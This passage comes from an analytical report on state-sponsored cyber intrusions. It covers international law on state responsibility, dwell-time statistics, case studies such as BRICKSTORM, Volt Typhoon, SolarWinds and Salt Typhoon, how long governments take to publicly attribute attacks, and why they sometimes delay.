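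Most contractors fall under the third row, and the International Court of Justice interprets "control" strictly. In 1986 it ruled that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels in Nicaragua whom it had financed, trained and equipped. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed the abuses. In 2007 the court confirmed that a state's instructions or control must concern the particular operation. It declined to decide state responsibility by the looser standard of "overall control", which the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had accepted for organised armed groups.

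If a police bureau hired i-Soon to break into a named person's inbox, the request would probably count as an instruction. If i-Soon broke in first and sold the emails to the bureau later, there would be no instruction. Buying the emails in secret would probably not count as adopting the intrusion, because the state would not have acknowledged the intrusion.

The public evidence on QTFY leaves a similar gap. Paying to use QTRouter does not give a government office control over everything else the group does. The American agencies name targets and technical flaws in their timeline of intrusions, but no customer for any particular operation. They note that the September 2024 intrusions came directly after a Chinese hacking exercise in which QTFY had played the attackers. The group may have learned of the flaws there, but that would not show who wanted data from the laboratories.

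Political statements need not meet this test. On 26 August 2026 the three agencies called QTFY "China-linked", while the Justice Department called it "state-sponsored". Greig's news report on the case opens with "Chinese government hackers", although it quotes an FBI official who described a network of hackers-for-hire and government clients. "China-linked" and "state-sponsored" have no fixed legal meaning, and either could describe a company that follows government orders or one that only sells to the government.

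American law also allows the government to act without proving that a state ordered the theft. Eichensehr explains that to prove economic espionage, which the five officers of Unit 61398 were charged with, prosecutors must show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. She adds that when the United States uses charges or sanctions to accuse another state, international law may require stronger evidence than American law does.

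## How long do state intruders stay before they are noticed?

Nobody can attribute an intrusion until someone notices it, so dwell time, the period an intruder goes unnoticed, limits how soon a government could name a culprit. An outsider may notice first, as when Dutch intelligence warned the Americans about Cozy Bear. Few agencies get to watch hackers at work, and most investigations start only after an alarm on the victim's network or a warning from elsewhere.

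### Why the usual figure misleads about spies

Mandiant, which Google now owns, has published statistics on its investigations since 2010. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of work on targeted attacks in 2025. The median dwell time, which is how long an intruder is present before being detected, was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 but far below 416 in 2011.

| Who revealed the intrusion | Share of cases in 2025 | Median dwell time |
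|---|---|---|
| The victim's own staff or systems | 52% | 9 days |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 days |
| The attackers, usually in a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

Intruders in espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, about four months. The median was the same for North Korean IT workers who got jobs under false identities.

The overall median is so much lower because it includes criminals as well as spies, and many criminals want the victim to know about the intrusion, while spies have good reason to stay hidden. The report's executive edition, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), found that attackers announced themselves in 44% of ransomware cases. The overall median therefore depends on the mix of cases as well as the quality of defences. Mandiant attributes the 2025 rise largely to espionage and the North Korean workers. Some of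 the long fall since 2011 may likewise reflect the growth of ransomware.

The median is also not affected by how long the longest cases last. If every intrusion longer than two weeks had lasted twice as long, the median would still have been 14 days. About 12% of the 2025 cases lasted more than six months, 6% more than a year, and 0.2% five years or more.

### BRICKSTORM: a year on machines that nobody watches

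BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets intruders return to a network. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025) describe intrusions that Mandiant investigated from March 2025 at American law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms. The intruders, whom the researchers suspect of links to China, went undetected for 393 days on average. A few very long stays can raise an average, so this figure is not directly comparable with Mandiant's medians.

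The intruders lasted this long mainly because they hid on devices without monitoring software. Companies install this software on laptops and ordinary servers, but it does not run on many network appliances, such as firewalls and remote-access gateways, or on the systems that manage virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Security teams often have no complete list of these devices and do not collect their logs. The intruders logged in to the server that controlled the company's virtual machines with real passwords, which they had probably captured from an appliance.

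In at least two cases they used that server to copy whole machines, including domain controllers, which store the password data for a network's accounts. The copies probably contained security software, but it never ran because the intruders never switched the copies on. They could read the files directly from the copied disk and then delete it. In one log, the intruders deleted the copy of a domain controller 28 minutes after giving the command to make it.

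The intruders also watched the people looking for them. At one company they installed a new version of BRICKSTORM after the investigation had begun, and programmed it to stay silent until a set date months later. In several other cases they removed the malware, and investigators found it only in old backups.

*BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with the NSA and Canada's cyber security centre, attributes the intrusions to Chinese state-sponsored hackers and describes one victim's case in detail. On 11 April 2024 the intruders used a web shell on one of the victim's web servers and copied a password database from a domain controller. They reached the internal network the next day and kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, almost 17 months after the first recorded activity. They may have had access for longer,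 because the records do not show when or how the web shell was planted.

The intruders stole the first passwords within hours. A thief who wanted one set of files, such as a model's weights, might also finish long before the victim noticed.

### Volt Typhoon: at least five years

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the United States and its allies attribute to the Chinese state. China disputes this. In February 2024, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory by CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies, reported "indications" that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims ran communications, energy, transport and water systems. The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt such services in a crisis or war.

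This purpose made the group harder to notice. A spy who wants documents has to keep sending data out of the network, whereas Volt Typhoon mostly needed to check that its access still worked. It typically broke in through a flaw in a firewall or similar device and obtained an administrator's password. It then logged in much as an employee would and used tools that come with Windows, which is called "living off the land". It rarely installed malware that a scanner could recognise. It routed its traffic through hijacked home and office routers to hide its origin, selectively deleted logs, and in some cases may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours.

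The group came back to renew its stolen passwords. At one organisation it probably copied the password database from three domain controllers over four years. At a water utility it spent nine months moving from server to server and reached one with saved connections to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation.

The best-documented victim is a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The intruders had been in its systems since February 2023, and the utility learned of them just before Thanksgiving that year, according to WaterISAC's *Dragos Case Study of Volt Typhoon’s Breach* (2025), a notice from the water industry's information-sharing body. They got in through a firewall flaw that was already a year old, according to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*. Headlines such as SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US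 Electric Grid for 300 Days* slightly overstate the time before discovery, unless they include days afterward, because even 1 February to Thanksgiving is only 295 days.

The FBI raised the alarm, CyberInsider reports. The utility had begun installing network monitoring from the industrial security company Dragos that August, but Dragos' threat-hunting service was not yet fully connected. Dragos' *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton’s Grid* (2025) says the company then sped up the installation, and its analysts confirmed that the intruders had been moving between machines close to the utility's control systems.

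### What a long stay destroys

Companies delete old records because storage costs money. The table compares the retention periods that Mandiant reports with an intrusion of 393 days.

| Record | How long companies keep it | How much of the stay it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed activity data from monitoring software | 7 to 30 days | The last 2% to 8% |
| Logs, in many companies | 90 days | The last 23% |
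| Alerts from monitoring software | Often 180 days or more | The last 46% or more |
| Logs, in some companies | 360 days | The last 92% |

Even a company in the bottom row would have lost its records of the first 33 days, including the break-in. Yoder and colleagues found that in many BRICKSTORM cases, no traces of the break-in remained.

The first days of an intrusion are often the most useful for attribution. To get in, intruders have to use an exploit, a deceptive email or a stolen password, and may have to try several tools. Any of these could match an earlier case. Once they have an administrator's password, most of what they do looks like routine maintenance. Internet providers and hosting companies also delete their records over time, so investigators who recover an address after a year may be unable to trace who used it.

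The victim may also be unable to tell what the intruders took, and investigators then lose a clue to the motive. Mandiant describes a client whose logs recorded all traffic from one part of its network to the cloud as coming from a single address, so investigators could not separate the compromised machines' traffic from the rest. Companies in this position may have to assume the worst about what was taken when they notify customers and regulators.

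Some intruders speed up the loss of evidence. One group, which Mandiant suspects of working for a state, deleted login records and falsified the dates on files it had changed. It also deleted its malware from the disk once the program was running in memory, where it could keep running because the servers rarely restarted. The group stayed undetected for several years.

Some evidence survives by accident. Backups may preserve a deleted program, and Windows servers keep a record of user access for much longer than their ordinary event logs. CISA advises Volt Typhoon's possible victims to assume that the group has been in their networks for a long time and to check longer-lived database logs, which may show that someone copied the password file. In the BRICKSTORM cases, logs showed that the intruders mostly copied machines between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC. That is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in China, but the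 timing is weak evidence of who was responsible.

A long stay can also help investigators if someone is recording it. Mandiant based its case against APT1 on two years of observed logins. Yoder and colleagues found no malware sample or command domain that BRICKSTORM's operators had used against more than one victim, which left investigators with less to compare.

### The intrusions that nobody counts

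Published dwell times leave out the intrusions that nobody has found, which are probably among the longest. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, the median dwell time was 14 days, and 61.6% of intrusions were discovered within 30 days. If there was one never-discovered intrusion for every four in those figures, the true median would be just over a month, because half of all intrusions would equal 62.5% of the known ones. If at least half of all espionage intrusions are never discovered, their dwell time has no finite median.

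The lengths of stay recorded in known cases may also be too short, because investigators count from the earliest trace they can find. If the logs go back only 90 days, the intrusion may have begun earlier.

Mandiant's mix of cases could bias the figures in either direction. Organisations that catch an intruder within an hour may not need to hire an outside investigator, so some of the shortest stays are missing. The figures also leave out victims who cannot afford an investigator, or who call a government agency or another company instead.

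Discoveries also come in waves, because after a company publicly describes a piece of malware, other organisations search for it and find infections that began years earlier. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told The Stack that he expected many organisations to find BRICKSTORM's operators this way. Each discovery adds a long dwell time to the statistics, so the median for espionage can rise even as defenders get better at finding spies.

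### What would shorten the stay

Security specialists broadly recommend watching the devices that intruders now hide on. A firewall's management address should contact little on the internet apart from its manufacturer, so Yoder and colleagues treat any other outgoing connection as very suspicious. They also suggest looking for appliances that log in to Windows computers and for unexplained copies of domain controllers. These checks do not depend on recognising particular malware, so they remain useful when intruders use a new sample for each victim. Mandiant adds that companies should send logs to a central store, where an intruder on one machine cannot erase them, and set an alarm for when a device stops sending them. Keeping logs for longer preserves evidence for use once an intruder is found, though it does not by itself reveal the intruder sooner.

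The evidence that such measures work is weaker than the advice suggests. Victims who noticed an intrusion themselves did so after a median of 9 days, compared with 25 days for those who heard from an outsider, but the victims who noticed it themselves may have faced clumsier intruders. The overall median time to detection rose from 2024 to 2025, even as the share of victims who noticed first rose from 43% to 52%.

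Individual cases are more encouraging. Yoder and colleagues know of several organisations that found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups for it. Mandiant had already worked out what to look for, so these scans would not have exposed the intruders in the first victims' systems. At Littleton, the new monitoring helped trace the intruders, but only after the FBI's call. Mandiant and Dragos also sell the services they recommend.

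A fairer test would use intrusions whose start date is known. Mandiant advises companies to hire "red teams", security specialists who imitate real attackers, and to measure how long their staff take to respond. Such exercises avoid the main bias in the published figures, because an intrusion the staff never notice still counts. But an exercise that lasts a few weeks cannot show whether anyone would notice a group that stays quiet for a year.

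## How long after discovery does a government name the culprit?

Officials often hint at a culprit within weeks of an intrusion becoming public, but governments usually take months to name one formally. The tables below cover 13 well-known cases. In the 12 that ended in a formal attribution, the median wait after the intrusion became public was 119 days, about four months, and the longest was 233. The US government has not formally attributed the thirteenth, the theft of personnel records from its Office of Personnel Management (OPM), more than 11 years later.

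Attribution lag starts at discovery, but many victims never say exactly when they discovered the intrusion, so the tables count from the day the public learned of it. This makes governments look faster than they were if the victim first kept quiet. The count stops at the first prepared official statement that holds a state, or hackers working for it, responsible. Remarks to reporters, leaks and statements that only say where the hackers came from count as hints.

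### Espionage cases

A dash means that no such step is publicly known before the formal attribution.

| Case | First access | Discovery | Made public | Company attribution | First official hint | Formal attribution | Days from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Personnel Management | By May 2014 | Apr 2015 | 4 Jun 2015 | Jun 2015 | 25 Jun 2015 | Never | – |
| Democratic National Committee | Summer 2015 | Apr 2016 | 14 Jun 2016 | 14 Jun 2016 | 26 Jul 2016 | 7 Oct 2016 | 115 |
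| SolarWinds | Sep 2019 or earlier | Nov 2020 | 13 Dec 2020 | – | 18 Dec 2020 | 15 Apr 2021 | 123 |
| Microsoft Exchange | Late 2020 | Early Jan 2021 | 2 Mar 2021 | 2 Mar 2021 | – | 19 Jul 2021 | 139 |
| UK Electoral Commission | Aug 2021 | Oct 2022 | 8 Aug 2023 | – | – | 25 Mar 2024 | 230 |
| Salt Typhoon | 2021 or earlier | By Sep 2024 | Late Sep 2024 | Sep 2024 | – | 25 Oct 2024 | About 30 |
| US Treasury | By Dec 2024 | 8 Dec 2024 | 30 Dec 2024 | – | – | 30 Dec 2024 | 0 |
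| Czech foreign ministry | 2022 | Not published | 28 May 2025 | – | – | 28 May 2025 | 0 |

### SolarWinds: from "likely Russian" to a named agency

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software many American agencies used to manage their networks. According to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), a summary by GAO, Congress's audit office, hackers entered the company's network in September 2019 and first inserted harmless test code into Orion. From February 2020 they inserted a backdoor, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to nearly 18,000 customers in software updates. The hackers then broke further into the systems of a much smaller number of those customers.

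The security company FireEye detected an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020 and traced it to Orion. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), published on 13 December, described the campaign in detail but named no country. FireEye gave the hackers a new label, UNC2452, because it had little evidence to match with earlier cases. One of the malicious programs shared no code with any known malware. The hackers often set up separate servers for each victim and mostly connected from IP addresses in the victim's own country.

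Politicians were less cautious. On 18 December Secretary of State Mike Pompeo became the first administration official to blame Moscow publicly, saying that Russia was "pretty clearly" responsible (Associated Press, *Mike Pompeo*, 2020). The next day President Trump wrote that it "may be China" (DW, *Trump downplays massive US cyberattack*, 2020). At the end of the month Wetzel (2020), in *SolarWinds Attribution*, a paper for the security company Recorded Future, called it premature to blame Russia before the evidence was in. Wetzel was concerned that analysts who had already settled on a suspect might look only for that suspect's habits.

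The investigating agencies first named a likely origin on 5 January 2021, 23 days after FireEye's report. The *Joint Statement* by the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA (2021) described the hackers as "likely Russian in origin" and their purpose as gathering intelligence. The agencies did not blame the Russian government, and the FBI listed "further attribution" among its remaining tasks.

The US government took another 100 days to formally name the culprit. On 15 April the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) named the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and reported that the intelligence agencies had high confidence in this judgement. The government announced sanctions and the expulsion of ten Russian diplomatic staff on the same day. Senior officials had already blamed Russia, but according to Bing (2021), in *White House blames Russian spy agency SVR for SolarWinds hack*, this was the first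 formal statement to identify a particular agency.

The lag was 123 days from publication and about five months from discovery. FireEye did not merge UNC2452 with APT29, its name for the SVR's hackers, until May 2022, 13 months after the White House had blamed the SVR. The government may have had intelligence that the company lacked, or the company may have required a closer technical match.

The start date of the campaign was still uncertain a year after the disclosure. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022) then moved it back to January 2019, based on a statement by SolarWinds' chief executive. This lengthened the time from first access to formal attribution from 19 months to 27, but did not change the time from discovery to attribution.

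### Microsoft Exchange: the company went first

Officials blamed Russia for the SolarWinds intrusion, while the company that had found it named nobody. In the Exchange case, Microsoft blamed Hafnium 139 days before the White House blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

On 12 March 2021, ten days after Microsoft's announcement, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that he could not yet attribute the attack but that the government would do so in the near future. The government attributed it four months later.

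The agencies could limit the damage without a culprit's name, which mattered more for diplomacy. CISA ordered federal agencies to deal with the vulnerable servers immediately, and the Justice Department began removing web shells from private companies' servers in April, three months before the attribution.

GAO found that agencies shared information slowly during both the Exchange and SolarWinds investigations, and that some had kept too few records to provide good evidence. Its report also shows how easily confidence levels get lost in retelling. GAO correctly reports in the body of its summary that the White House had "a high degree of confidence" in blaming China, but in the short version for general readers it writes only that Chinese government affiliates "likely" exploited the Exchange flaw.

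### Salt Typhoon: the country in a month, a company in four

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for hackers who broke into American telephone and internet companies. *The Wall Street Journal* revealed the campaign in late September 2024 and reported soon after that the hackers might have reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

In January 2025 Jen Easterly, then head of CISA, said that the agency's analysts had found the same hackers on federal networks before anyone knew about the wider campaign. That discovery helped law enforcement obtain copies of servers the hackers were using. The date of the discovery is not public, so the true attribution lag is unknown, but it must be longer than the 30 days in the table.

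On 25 October 2024, the FBI and CISA announced that they were investigating access to telecommunications networks "by actors affiliated with the People's Republic of China". Their initial attribution of the SolarWinds intrusion had included the word "likely", but this one did not. On 13 November they described what the hackers had taken: customers' call records, the private communications of a small number of people, most of them in government or politics, and some information about court-ordered surveillance. By the end of December, the White House had counted nine American telecommunications companies among the victims.

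The first statement did not identify who in China was responsible. On 17 January 2025, a little under four months after the first news report, the Treasury sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology. It accused the company of direct involvement in Salt Typhoon and said the Ministry of State Security had strong ties to it. In August 2025, agencies from 13 countries published a joint advisory that named two more Chinese companies and dated the activity to at least 2021. China denies involvement.

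At the level of a specific agency or company, then, the three investigations moved at much the same speed:

| Campaign | First statement about the country | Agency or company named |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds | 23 days ("likely Russian in origin") | 123 days |
| Microsoft Exchange | 139 days | 139 days |
| Salt Typhoon | About 30 days | About 114 days |

Attribution appears four times as fast for Salt Typhoon as for SolarWinds in the main table, mostly because the FBI and CISA were willing to link the Salt Typhoon hackers to the Chinese state early.

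### The other espionage cases

The hackers who broke into the Office of Personnel Management copied background checks and other records covering more than 21 million people, including many with security clearances. On 25 June 2015, three weeks after the disclosure, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, called China "the leading suspect". The US government never formally attributed the intrusion. In February 2020 Attorney General William Barr listed the theft among Chinese thefts of personal data while announcing charges over the intrusion at the credit agency Equifax. If that remark counts as attribution, the lag was more than four and a half years.

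The Democratic National Committee's staff noticed intruders in late April 2016 and called in CrowdStrike, which publicly blamed two Russian groups on 14 June. The US intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security blamed the Russian government on 7 October, 115 days after CrowdStrike's announcement. The lag is over a year if counted from September 2015, when the FBI first warned the committee about an intrusion. It is debatable whether that warning counts as discovery, because the committee's technical staff did not act on it effectively.

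The UK Electoral Commission waited longest to disclose an intrusion. It noticed suspicious activity in October 2022, and found that hackers had been in its systems since August 2021 and could read copies of the electoral registers. It told the public in August 2023. The government blamed a Chinese state-affiliated organisation in March 2024, about 17 months after the discovery and 230 days after the public disclosure.

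The zeros in the table leave out the time between discovery and disclosure. On 8 December 2024, a software supplier told the US Treasury that hackers had used a stolen key to get into the department's computers. The Treasury informed Congress on 30 December and blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in the same letter. That was still fast, at 22 days from discovery, and less than three weeks later the Treasury sanctioned a man it accused of taking part. In May 2025, the Czech government disclosed the intrusion into its foreign ministry and on the same day blamed APT31, a group it linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The campaign had begun in 2022, but the Czechs did not announce when they had noticed it, so their investigation may have taken weeks or years.

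### Sabotage cases

Hackers may spend months in a network before sabotaging it, but the victim usually notices the damage once computers stop working. The sabotage becomes public so soon after discovery that the delays in the table can start from the day of the attack.

| Case | Attack | Company attribution | First official hint | Formal attribution | Days from attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 Nov 2014 | – | 17 Dec 2014 | 19 Dec 2014 | 25 |
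| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 | 22 May 2017 | 27 Oct 2017 | 19 Dec 2017 | 221 |
| NotPetya | 27 Jun 2017 | 30 Jun 2017 | 1 Jul 2017 | 15 Feb 2018 | 233 |
| Viasat | 24 Feb 2022 | 31 Mar 2022 | 24 Mar 2022 | 10 May 2022 | 75 |
| Poland's grid | 29 Dec 2025 | 23 Jan 2026 | 13 Jan 2026 | 13 Jul 2026 | 196 |

The FBI took less than four weeks to accuse North Korea of wiping computers at the film studio Sony Pictures, though some outside experts disputed its conclusion. The United States and Britain took more than seven months to formally accuse North Korea of the WannaCry attack, in which a program spread across the world, locked people's files and demanded a ransom. Before that formal accusation, the British security minister, Ben Wallace, had already blamed North Korea in a radio interview.

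NotPetya, which was disguised as ransomware, destroyed data at companies in Ukraine and far beyond. The 233 days are counted from the attack to the statements by Britain and the United States. But Ukraine's security service had accused Russia's security services in writing on 1 July 2017, four days after the attack. Under a strict definition, that was the first formal attribution by a government. The table counts it as a hint because Ukraine was already fighting Russia, and no ally of Ukraine had yet endorsed the accusation. This is a judgement call, and it affects the averages considerably.

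In the Viasat case, hackers disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems as Russia invaded Ukraine. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia 75 days later.

The most recent case, in Poland, is unusually well documented. CERT Polska, the country's national incident response team, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026). The hackers had been in the heating plant's network for a long time and had stolen information about its operations. Security software blocked their attempt to erase the plant's data.

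Ministers began to accuse Russia about two weeks after the attack, according to The Moscow Times' *Poland Accuses Russia of Launching Major Cyberattack on Energy Grid* (2026). On 15 January, Prime Minister Donald Tusk said that "everything indicates" that groups directly linked to the Russian services were responsible, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). No company had published an attribution by then. On 23 January the Slovak security company ESET (2026) attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a group associated with Russian military intelligence. A week later CERT Polska pointed to a different cluster, known by names including Berserk Bear and Static Tundra, because the hackers' servers and relays largely matched that cluster's.

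Then little happened in public for over five months. In late March, The Star's *Poland faced a surge in cyberattacks in 2025* (2026) still reported that experts suspected hackers linked to the Russian secret services. On 13 July Britain and the European Union blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and announced their first joint package of cyber sanctions. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* directly attributes the grid attack to Centre 16, and the *Statement by the High Representative on behalf of the European Union*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), accuses it of sabotaging Polish infrastructure. In 2021 the EU had said only that the Exchange hackers operated from Chinese territory.

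Poland, the victim, left its allies to name the culprit. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomes the EU's findings about Centre 16 but does not mention the attack on the grid.

The technical work doesn't seem to account for most of the 196 days. CERT Polska had matched the attack to a cluster after 32 days, and The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* notes that this cluster was linked to the FSB. But the match didn't prove who gave the order, and investigators still had more to learn about the attack. The government had mentioned two heating plants in January, but CERT Polska's first report described only one. Its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) analyzes the second, after an investigation of more than three months that uncovered a new way in through a private mobile data network.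 The allies named the culprit before this report completed the public technical account in August.

### What the medians can bear

A median can include a case in which no government has named a culprit because, even without an end date, it can be ranked as longer than all the others.

| Cases | Clock starts at | Number named | Median, named cases only | Median including OPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
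| Espionage | Publication | 7 | 115 days | 119 days |
| Espionage, where the discovery date is known | Discovery | 5 | Just over 5 months | About 6 months |
| Sabotage | Attack | 5 | 196 days | No unnamed case |
| All | Publication or attack | 12 | 119 days | 123 days |

Governments appear to take much longer to attribute sabotage than espionage when the delay is measured from when the intrusion became public. Much of that difference disappears when the delay is measured from discovery, because victims of espionage can investigate for months before telling anyone, while victims of sabotage rarely can.

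There are so few cases that treating one or two differently can change the medians. If Ukraine's early statement on NotPetya counts as the formal attribution, the sabotage median falls from 196 days to 75. The overall median rises from 119 days to 131 without the two espionage cases in which the government disclosed the intrusion and named the culprit at the same time.

The selection of cases matters even more, since these are famous partly because governments named somebody. OPM is the only one in which no government named a culprit. Across all state intrusions, the share that no government ever attributes is probably much larger. If it is more than half, the typical intrusion is never attributed and has no lag to measure.

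Hints come much sooner, at a median of 22 days after publication or the attack in the eight cases with a recorded hint. A foreign government would often learn within a month that it was under suspicion, although in the SolarWinds case the president contradicted his own secretary of state within a day.

### Why the European Repository's figure is shorter

Attribution seems quicker than in the 13 famous cases when we look at EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, which holds 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. EuRepoC finds that most attributions come within four months of the start of an incident.

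A lag of four months from the start of an intrusion at first seems hard to reconcile with one of four months from publication. EuRepoC's *Codebook* (2023) dates the start to the earliest access to the victim's network, or even the earliest attempt, so the four-month figure should be longer than the lags above. Of the seven espionage cases that ended in an attribution, only the Treasury intrusion could plausibly have been attributed within four months of its start. The Exchange attribution came more than six months after the first intrusions, the Electoral Commission's after 31 months and Salt Typhoon's after about three years or more.

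This is because EuRepoC mostly measures other kinds of attribution. If a hacker floods a website with traffic and claims responsibility the same day, the attribution time is zero. Such claims are common, especially among criminals and patriotic hackers from Russia. Security companies also publish far more attributions than governments do, and they don't have to consult allies or prepare sanctions first. EuRepoC notes that official and legal attributions tend to take longer than leaks and hackers' own claims.

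EuRepoC's counting rule adds to the effect, because it counts every attribution of an incident separately. Suppose three companies name a group in the first two months and a government follows in the eighth month. Three of the four attributions then fall within four months, so the incident makes attribution look fast even though the government was slow. The figure fairly describes when someone first names a culprit in public, but it is a poor guide to when a government will do so.

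Even in this data, some attributions come 50 months or more after the incident began. When a government finally solves an old intrusion, it raises the average delay for that period.

### Has naming become faster?

EuRepoC reports that the average time to attribution has fallen. If incidents are grouped by the year they began, part of that fall may be due to missing data. An intrusion that started in 2025 and that a government will attribute in 2029 cannot be counted yet, so the averages for recent years include only the quick attributions. The share of hackers who announce themselves may also have grown, which would lower the average even if investigators worked no faster.

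The 13 cases are not enough to tell whether governments have become faster at naming culprits. Among named cases, the median lag was 168 days for those that became public from 2014 to 2017 and 99 days for those from 2020 onwards. Much of the drop comes from two recent cases with a lag of zero, without which the later median is 131 days. If Ukraine's statement on NotPetya counts as naming the culprit, the earlier median falls to 70 days and governments appear to have slowed down.

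The individual cases don't form a trend either. The FBI named North Korea 25 days after the attack on Sony in 2014, while Poland's allies took 196 days to name a culprit in 2026. The attribution of QTFY in August 2026 came 23 months after the group attacked American energy laboratories, but the date of the attacks' discovery is not public.

There is better evidence for a narrower change, which is that American agencies have become readier to name a country early and add details later. In the Salt Typhoon and Treasury cases, they blamed hackers tied to the Chinese state within about a month of publication or discovery, then named a company or a person in January 2025. In 2021, they formally blamed a state only after 123 days for SolarWinds and 139 days for Exchange. But the recent evidence is two cases from one government in one winter, and both involved China, which American agencies were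 already accusing of similar intrusions.

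## Why are culprits often named late or not at all?

A government that names nobody may not know who was responsible, or it may know and choose not to say. Egloff's *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?* distinguishes "sense-making", which is establishing what happened, from "meaning-making", which is deliberately trying to influence how others interpret it. Public attribution is part of meaning-making. The typical lag of about four months covers both processes, so it overstates how long the investigation takes.

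### Knowing before speaking

In one case the delay between identifying the culprits and naming them publicly is known almost to the day. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague was investigating the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. According to *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021), four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, flew to Amsterdam on 10 April 2018. British intelligence warned the Dutch the next day. On 13 April Dutch officers caught the four in a car near the OPCW's headquarters, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch government announced this on 4 October, 174 days later. Russia presumably knew much sooner, since the Dutch had detained its officers and sent them home.

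In two cases described earlier, governments also took a long time to name the culprit publicly. American prosecutors kept Xu Zewei's indictment sealed for about 20 months, and the Dutch were reportedly watching Cozy Bear from 2014, almost seven years before the White House formally tied the group to the SVR.

Three cases show that governments sometimes know who the culprit is long before they say so, but not that this is typical. The cases are also unusual, because the Dutch had caught one set of hackers in person and broken into the network of another. Outsiders cannot count any cases in which an agency identifies a culprit and never tells anyone.

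### Egloff and Smeets's framework

Egloff and Smeets begin with what a government hopes to gain. By naming a culprit, it may want to:

- establish what states may and may not do
- deter or pressure the culprit
- force the hackers to replace their tools
- get other potential victims to protect themselves
- build cooperation with allies
- improve the standing of its own agencies

A government that has identified who was behind an intrusion can publish what it knows, raise the matter privately with the culprit, or keep the knowledge to itself and its partners. Four sets of factors help or hinder it.

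| Factor | Reasons to name the culprit | Reasons to wait or stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | The evidence is strong and safe to show | Publication would expose a source or end useful surveillance |
| Severity | The intrusion broke a rule that the accuser keeps | It was ordinary spying, or the hackers want publicity |
| Geopolitics | An accusation would add leverage in negotiations | The culprit is an ally, or talks would suffer |
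| Follow-up | Sanctions, charges or allied support are ready | No response is ready, or a trial is planned |

The framework does not assign weights to these factors, so it cannot predict what a government will do. It is more useful for explaining why two similar intrusions can have such different outcomes.

**Protecting sources.** At a press conference, the Dutch could show the GRU officers' passports, photographs of their equipment and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to the airport in Moscow. They lost little by this, because Russia already knew how they had got these things. Egloff and Smeets argue that the press conference would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU. That difficulty may be why the Dutch have never published their evidence on Cozy Bear.

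A government may delay naming hackers so that it can keep watching them. Hackers who learn they are being watched may change their methods, go quiet or abandon the operation. An ally may be watching the same group, so one government's announcement can ruin another's surveillance. Egloff and Smeets therefore expect a government to wait until it has learned all it can. However, a security company or a journalist may publish first. Publication occasionally helps analysts, who can watch the hackers rush to clean up.

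**The kind of intrusion.** Most states spy, and international law barely regulates espionage in peacetime. A government that condemns ordinary spying can be accused of doing the same. This may be one reason the United States never formally attributed the theft of the OPM's personnel records, which any foreign intelligence service would want. Egloff and Smeets advise that governments wanting to set rules should pick acts they would not commit themselves, such as industrial espionage. Stealing a company's model weights could well count as industrial espionage.

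Prosecutors may want to keep charges secret so that a suspect keeps travelling and can be arrested abroad. Xu was arrested on a trip to Italy, which he might not have taken if he had known about the charges. Egloff and Smeets add that a government's public accusation can make a fair trial harder, because the state has already declared the defendant guilty.

**Trade and diplomacy.** The United States unsealed its charges against the five Chinese army officers in 2014 while the two countries were preparing for a presidential summit. Egloff and Smeets credit the indictment with making cybersecurity a priority for the presidents. An accusation at the wrong moment could also spoil a negotiation. Few governments would admit to withholding one to protect a trade deal, so outsiders can rarely document the motive.

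Officials may hold back a culprit's name until they have a response to announce. The White House named the SVR on the day it imposed sanctions over SolarWinds, and Britain and the EU did the same with the FSB's Centre 16 in 2026. The timing alone doesn't prove that officials held back the names until the sanctions were ready.

### How the United States, Britain and the European Union decide

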